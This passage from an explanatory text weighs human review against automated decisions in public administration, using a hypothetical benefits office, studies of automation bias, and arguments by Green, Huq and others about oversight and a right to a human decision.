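Applying the principle of transparency would change the benefits office considerably, because applicants and courts would learn how many planted errors the caseworkers catch. An office that keeps replacing its reviewers may lose the people who catch the most errors, since the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were best at resisting wrong suggestions. It seems better to rotate the auditors and keep experienced caseworkers in place, giving them regular breaks from the tool.

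Laux acknowledges that his proposal cannot remove all risk from AI systems. The EDPS adds that the proposal may fail if the organisation's norms are biased, since several people who share a bias will approve the same unfair decisions.

### When to change the work, retrain or stop

Retraining is often the first response to a bad result, but it helps only when users lack knowledge or practice. The pattern of errors can show what else might be wrong:

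| Result | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers miss more planted errors late in the day or in busy weeks | Fatigue or workload | Shorten the sessions, vary the tasks or reduce the number of files |
| One caseworker keeps missing errors that colleagues catch | A gap in knowledge | Retrain on those errors and test again |
| Accuracy without the tool falls, but accuracy with it holds steady | Fading skill | Assign more files without the recommendation |
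| Almost everyone misses the same kind of error | Missing evidence, a misleading screen or a fault in the tool | Repair the cause |
| Approvals rise, but caseworkers catch as many planted errors as before | Probably a better tool | Leave the work as it is and keep testing |

The office should decide what counts as failure before it sees the results. Suppose it requires caseworkers to catch at least 60% of planted errors. If they catch 140 of 200, the whole range of plausible rates is above 60%, so they pass. If they catch 100 of 200, the range is about 43% to 57%, so they fail. If they catch 14 of 20, the range includes rates above and below 60%, so the office needs to test more cases.

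If the catch rate stays too low after repairs and retraining, and the missed errors do serious harm, the office should stop using the tool for that kind of case. It should also stop if caseworkers who have the tool do worse than those who have never had it. Bainbridge took a similar view of industrial plants that can fail very fast. She wrote that nobody should build such a plant if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

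The office can stop using the tool only if it can manage without it, and its five caseworkers have less than half the time they would need to read every file in full. The office therefore needs to agree in advance where extra staff would come from and which applications they would decide first. It also needs caseworkers who still know how to decide an application without the tool.

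## Choosing between a human decision and an automated one with review

If caseworkers still catch too few errors after the benefits office has repaired its tool and retrained them, their sign-off is not an adequate safeguard. The office then has three options. It can give caseworkers what they need to decide each case themselves. It can let the tool decide, tell applicants so, and have caseworkers handle the reviews. Or it can stop using the tool. The ICO presents the first two options to employers who use recruitment tools. In the EU, the second is available only where Article 22 allows automated decisions.

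In the earlier example, the tool alone made 100 wrong decisions in 1,000 files, while careful caseworkers who saw its recommendations made 60 and careless ones made 130. Keeping people in the process can therefore lead to fewer or more wrong decisions than automating it, depending on how careful they are.

If caseworkers sign everything unread, the office sends out the same 100 wrong decisions as it would through open automation and uses 9,000 minutes a week that caseworkers could spend on reviews. Applicants are also worse off because they believe someone has already considered their case.

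### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green's argument has four steps:

1. These policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors and biases, and to consider what it leaves out.
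2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
3. The policies therefore make flawed tools seem safe enough to use, and shift the blame for their mistakes to the staff who operate them.
4. Institutions should have to justify a tool, and show that the planned oversight works, before they use it.

For the second step, Green cites London police who used live facial recognition and judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Training can reduce automation bias but does not eliminate it. Green also points to judges whose overrides made decisions harsher or more racially unequal.

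A 2016 court case illustrates the false sense of safety. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. The court worried about the score's errors and biases, but judicial discretion did not make the score more accurate.

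Green gives an example of misplaced blame from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but they had not chosen the system.

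Under Green's proposal, an agency would explain in writing why the tool suits the decision. It would then test the planned oversight in experiments, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the tool. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly allows city departments to use surveillance technology only with the council's approval.

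Green would ban some tools altogether. If people object to police facial recognition because it expands surveillance, having an officer catch every false match does not address their objection, and may even make the system harder to oppose.

### The reply that some review is better than none

A defender of oversight can answer that imperfect reviewers still catch some errors, and the child protection screeners in Allegheny County are good evidence for this. When the tool displayed a score between 11 and 15, screeners sent about 30% of reports for investigation, but almost 60% of those whose scores the software fault had made too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that more than half of the investigated reports with underestimated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range. The screeners seem to have recognised families who needed help despite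 the underestimated scores.

The screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. They sent 66% of the reports marked "mandatory screen-in" for investigation, and still sent 57% of those that should not have had the mark. Some of these families may have needed a visit anyway, so the 57% may include correct decisions.

This study shows that Green's second step is too strong if it means people can never oversee an algorithm. But it supports the fourth step, because the screeners had advantages an agency cannot take for granted. They had access to the original records, and De-Arteaga and colleagues also credit the time the screeners had to inspect those records and their experience of deciding without a score.

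The reply also assumes that the tool will be used, and compares review only with no review. Suppose an office buys a tool that is wrong in 300 of 1,000 cases, and its caseworkers catch half of the errors without introducing any. Review prevents 150 wrong decisions, but 150 remain. If the caseworkers would have made only 120 wrong decisions without the tool, the office was better off before it bought the tool.

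### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, it uses Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in performance in standard deviations. A *g* of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

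People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The loss occurred in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as caseworkers do. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of these experiments show the pattern:

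| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. People who could hardly tell fake reviews from real ones were also poor at recognizing when the AI was wrong.

That analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. The results up to October 2026 are similar. People with AI beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI alone.

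The newer analysis excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so the 2024 results remain more relevant to a risk score or an income check. An office cannot predict from either average what its own staff will do. The benefits tool made fewer errors than unaided caseworkers, but the careful caseworkers still improved on it.

Individual users also differ. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm's recommendations. Those judges may have been better at picking out what mattered in the additional information they had.

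The averages help explain why both sides of the argument over oversight can cite good evidence. If the law requires a person to decide, the relevant comparison is with that person working alone, and adding a tool often helps. If the law allows automation, the office also has to compare a person using the tool with the tool alone, and adding the person often makes the decisions worse.

Dividing a task between a person and an AI may work better than having the person check a finished answer. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is only an association, and the 2024 analysis found just three experiments that had divided the work in advance. For example, the benefits tool could add up an applicant's payments while a caseworker decides whether a loan from the applicant's sister counts as income.

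### What people give up for control

An organisation may keep a person in the process because people are more willing to use a tool they can correct. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* summarises an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova with 292 students at ETH Zurich. The students used short profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or another person, and knew that both were equally accurate on average.

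When the students had to accept the model's estimate unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the estimate raised this by seven percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to correct large errors than small ones, and when they did correct large ones, they tended to adjust the estimate too little.

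The students had only short profiles to work from, so the experiment is weak evidence about well-informed users. But it does show that people's willingness to use a tool is a poor sign that they are improving it.

Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, studied how people weigh control against better results when they delegate a decision of their own. In three experiments with 841 participants in total, people compared algorithms and human decision-makers for financial and romantic choices. The options differed in how much control they left to the participant and how much benefit they offered. Schaap and Bosse found little sign that people reject algorithms by default. Participants cared about both control and benefit, and the relative importance of the two depended on the kind of choice.

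These results do not show that benefits applicants would accept an automated refusal. Someone who lets an algorithm invest their savings can take the money back, but an applicant did not choose the benefits office and cannot go to another one. The results do give the office a reason to ask applicants what they want, because some might prefer an automated answer today to a caseworker's answer in five weeks.

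### Reasons for a human decision that do not depend on accuracy

Even if a tool made fewer errors than any caseworker, there could be reasons to want a person to decide. One is answerability, meaning that someone can explain the decision and take responsibility for it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to use AI for rulings on contested unemployment benefits. The AI would analyse hearing transcripts and evidence and recommend a ruling, which an official called a referee would review and sign. The aim was to cut the time for each ruling from three hours to five minutes.

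A referee who spends five minutes on a case could repeat the AI's reasons to the claimant, but might not be able to explain why the evidence led to that result. A referee who disagreed would have to revise the document, and the department would investigate the discrepancy. The plan would therefore put a referee's name on each ruling while making it harder for the referee to take responsibility for it.

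*Law and Empathy in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2023) argues that an agency can justify an automated decision by explaining what the algorithm is for and showing that it does the job at least as well as the previous process. Similarly, an official who fines a company for storing food at the wrong temperature has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but not explain how it works. This kind of justification works for an income calculation, which others can check, but less well for a score that supposedly measures whether a claimant is credible, because there is no agreed measure of credibility to compare it with.

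Another reason to choose a human decision is mercy. Suppose an applicant misses a deadline because her child is in hospital, and the rules call for a refusal but let officials make exceptions. A caseworker can decide that insisting on the deadline would be wrong. The office could program an exception for hospital stays, but then it would need others for funerals, floods and any other good reason for missing a deadline.

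That also makes it hard to automate attention to unusual cases. Green points out that an algorithm follows rules someone set in advance, so it cannot adapt them to a situation nobody foresaw. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, add that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. In their view, the flaws in human decisions are therefore not enough to show that a machine would be an improvement.

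These reasons support a decision by someone who considers the case, so they do not justify a sign-off by someone who has not read it. Coglianese thinks automation could make government more accurate and accountable, but wants people to be able to talk to an official, express their views and have their difficulties acknowledged. An office could automate its decisions and still have caseworkers listen to people and acknowledge their difficulties, which would address some of the reasons for a human decision.

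### The case against a general right to a human decision

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that there should be no general right to a human decision from the state. People choose an algorithm's data and goals, so almost every automated decision already involves people. The right is therefore meaningful only if it requires human judgement after the algorithm has classified the person.

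Huq argues that accuracy does not justify a right to a human decision, because algorithms often make fewer errors than people on the tasks that both can do. The need for an explanation does not justify it either, since other people's minds are opaque too. Dignity could even favour an automated decision, because someone who applies for welfare may find it humiliating to have a stranger judge their life, and might prefer a system that cannot look down on them. Mercy does not justify the right, because by definition nobody is entitled to mercy.

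The hardest case for Huq is one where the affected person has information the system lacks. An American woman, Catherine Taylor, could not get housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when a conscientious employee looked into it. Huq accepts that this was unjust, but warns against designing a system around one such case. If people reviewed every automated decision, they might introduce more errors than they corrected.

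Huq's example of this danger is federal sentencing in the United States. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer had to follow the sentencing guidelines, a simple points-based system. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and almost doubled in some places. Some studies also found larger racial disparities.

This objection is strong against having a person check every decision, but weaker against review on request. A reviewer who examines only cases where someone supplies new evidence has fewer chances to overturn correct decisions, and has information the algorithm did not use. Such a review would have been enough for Taylor if she had known what to contest.

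Huq also asks for a justification that covers every kind of decision. Shany (2023) examines how advocates and lawmakers have justified new human rights in practice, using moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. By that standard, a right to a human decision might need only enough people to agree that some decisions should not be left to machines, although political support would not make the resulting decisions better.

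Instead, Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The algorithm would have to avoid flawed training data, meet the industry's usual standards, and respect privacy, equality and fair procedure. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes this more broadly as a right to better decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them. Such a right would help applicants whom a bad tool wrongly refuses, but most would need an auditor or a court to discover that the tool was bad.

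In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) similarly concludes that the right in Article 22 of the GDPR has failed to secure either accuracy or dignity. Adam-Prassl wants the law to support human agency in other ways, because keeping people in the loop is not enough.

Huq considers machines unsuitable where there is too little past data, where nobody can measure what matters, or where the decision has an ethical component. A law could therefore require human decisions in those areas without creating a general right to them.

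### Two decisions in the benefits office

Green combines two of these considerations in a grid: how much discretion the decision needs, and how trustworthy the tool is, given what is at stake.

| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy tool** | The tool decides, mostly or entirely | A person decides, with the tool's help only if tests show that it improves decisions |
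| **Untrustworthy tool** | A person decides, with the tool's help only if tests show that it improves decisions | A person decides without the tool |

Suppose the benefits office makes two kinds of decision. The first is whether an applicant's income last month was below €1,200. The law defines income, so two people with the same documents should get the same answer, and the office can measure how often the tool is wrong. If the tool uses current records and makes fewer errors than caseworkers do, whether or not they use it, the office should automate this decision if the law permits.

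The refusal letter would then have to say that the decision was automated. Cases with conflicting records would go to a caseworker before any refusal took effect. The office would still have to check a random sample of files, because applicants have little reason to report a mistaken grant.

The second decision is whether to let someone keep money the office paid them by mistake. Suppose the law allows this if repayment would be "unreasonable". One caseworker might excuse a father who spent the money on his daughter's school trip, while another might ask him to repay it in instalments, and neither would have made a factual error. A tool trained on past decisions could predict what caseworkers usually decide, but it could not determine whether those decisions were right.

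A person should therefore make this decision. The tool could calculate the debt and collect the documents, but it should not recommend an answer unless tests show that its recommendations improve the decisions. Since there is no answer key, the office could test this by having two caseworkers decide the same files separately and compare their reasons, and by checking whether people in similar circumstances got similar results. The office could also let applicants explain their circumstances in writing, to spare them the humiliation that Huq describes.

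Automating income decisions would help free caseworkers to decide requests to keep an overpayment. If 100 people a week make such a request and each takes 45 minutes, the office needs 4,500 minutes, or half of its caseworkers' time. The other half is enough for 150 half-hour reviews of income decisions, minus whatever time the office spends on random checks and conflicting records.

If the office cannot spare 45 minutes for each request, having a tool recommend answers for caseworkers to sign would not solve the problem. The office could instead let people wait, with repayments on hold, or ask the legislature for a simpler rule, such as cancelling every debt below €200. That rule would give some people more help than they need and none to someone who owes €210 and cannot pay. But small debts would no longer require discretion, so a computer could decide those cases, anyone could check the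 decisions, and caseworkers would have more time for larger debts.
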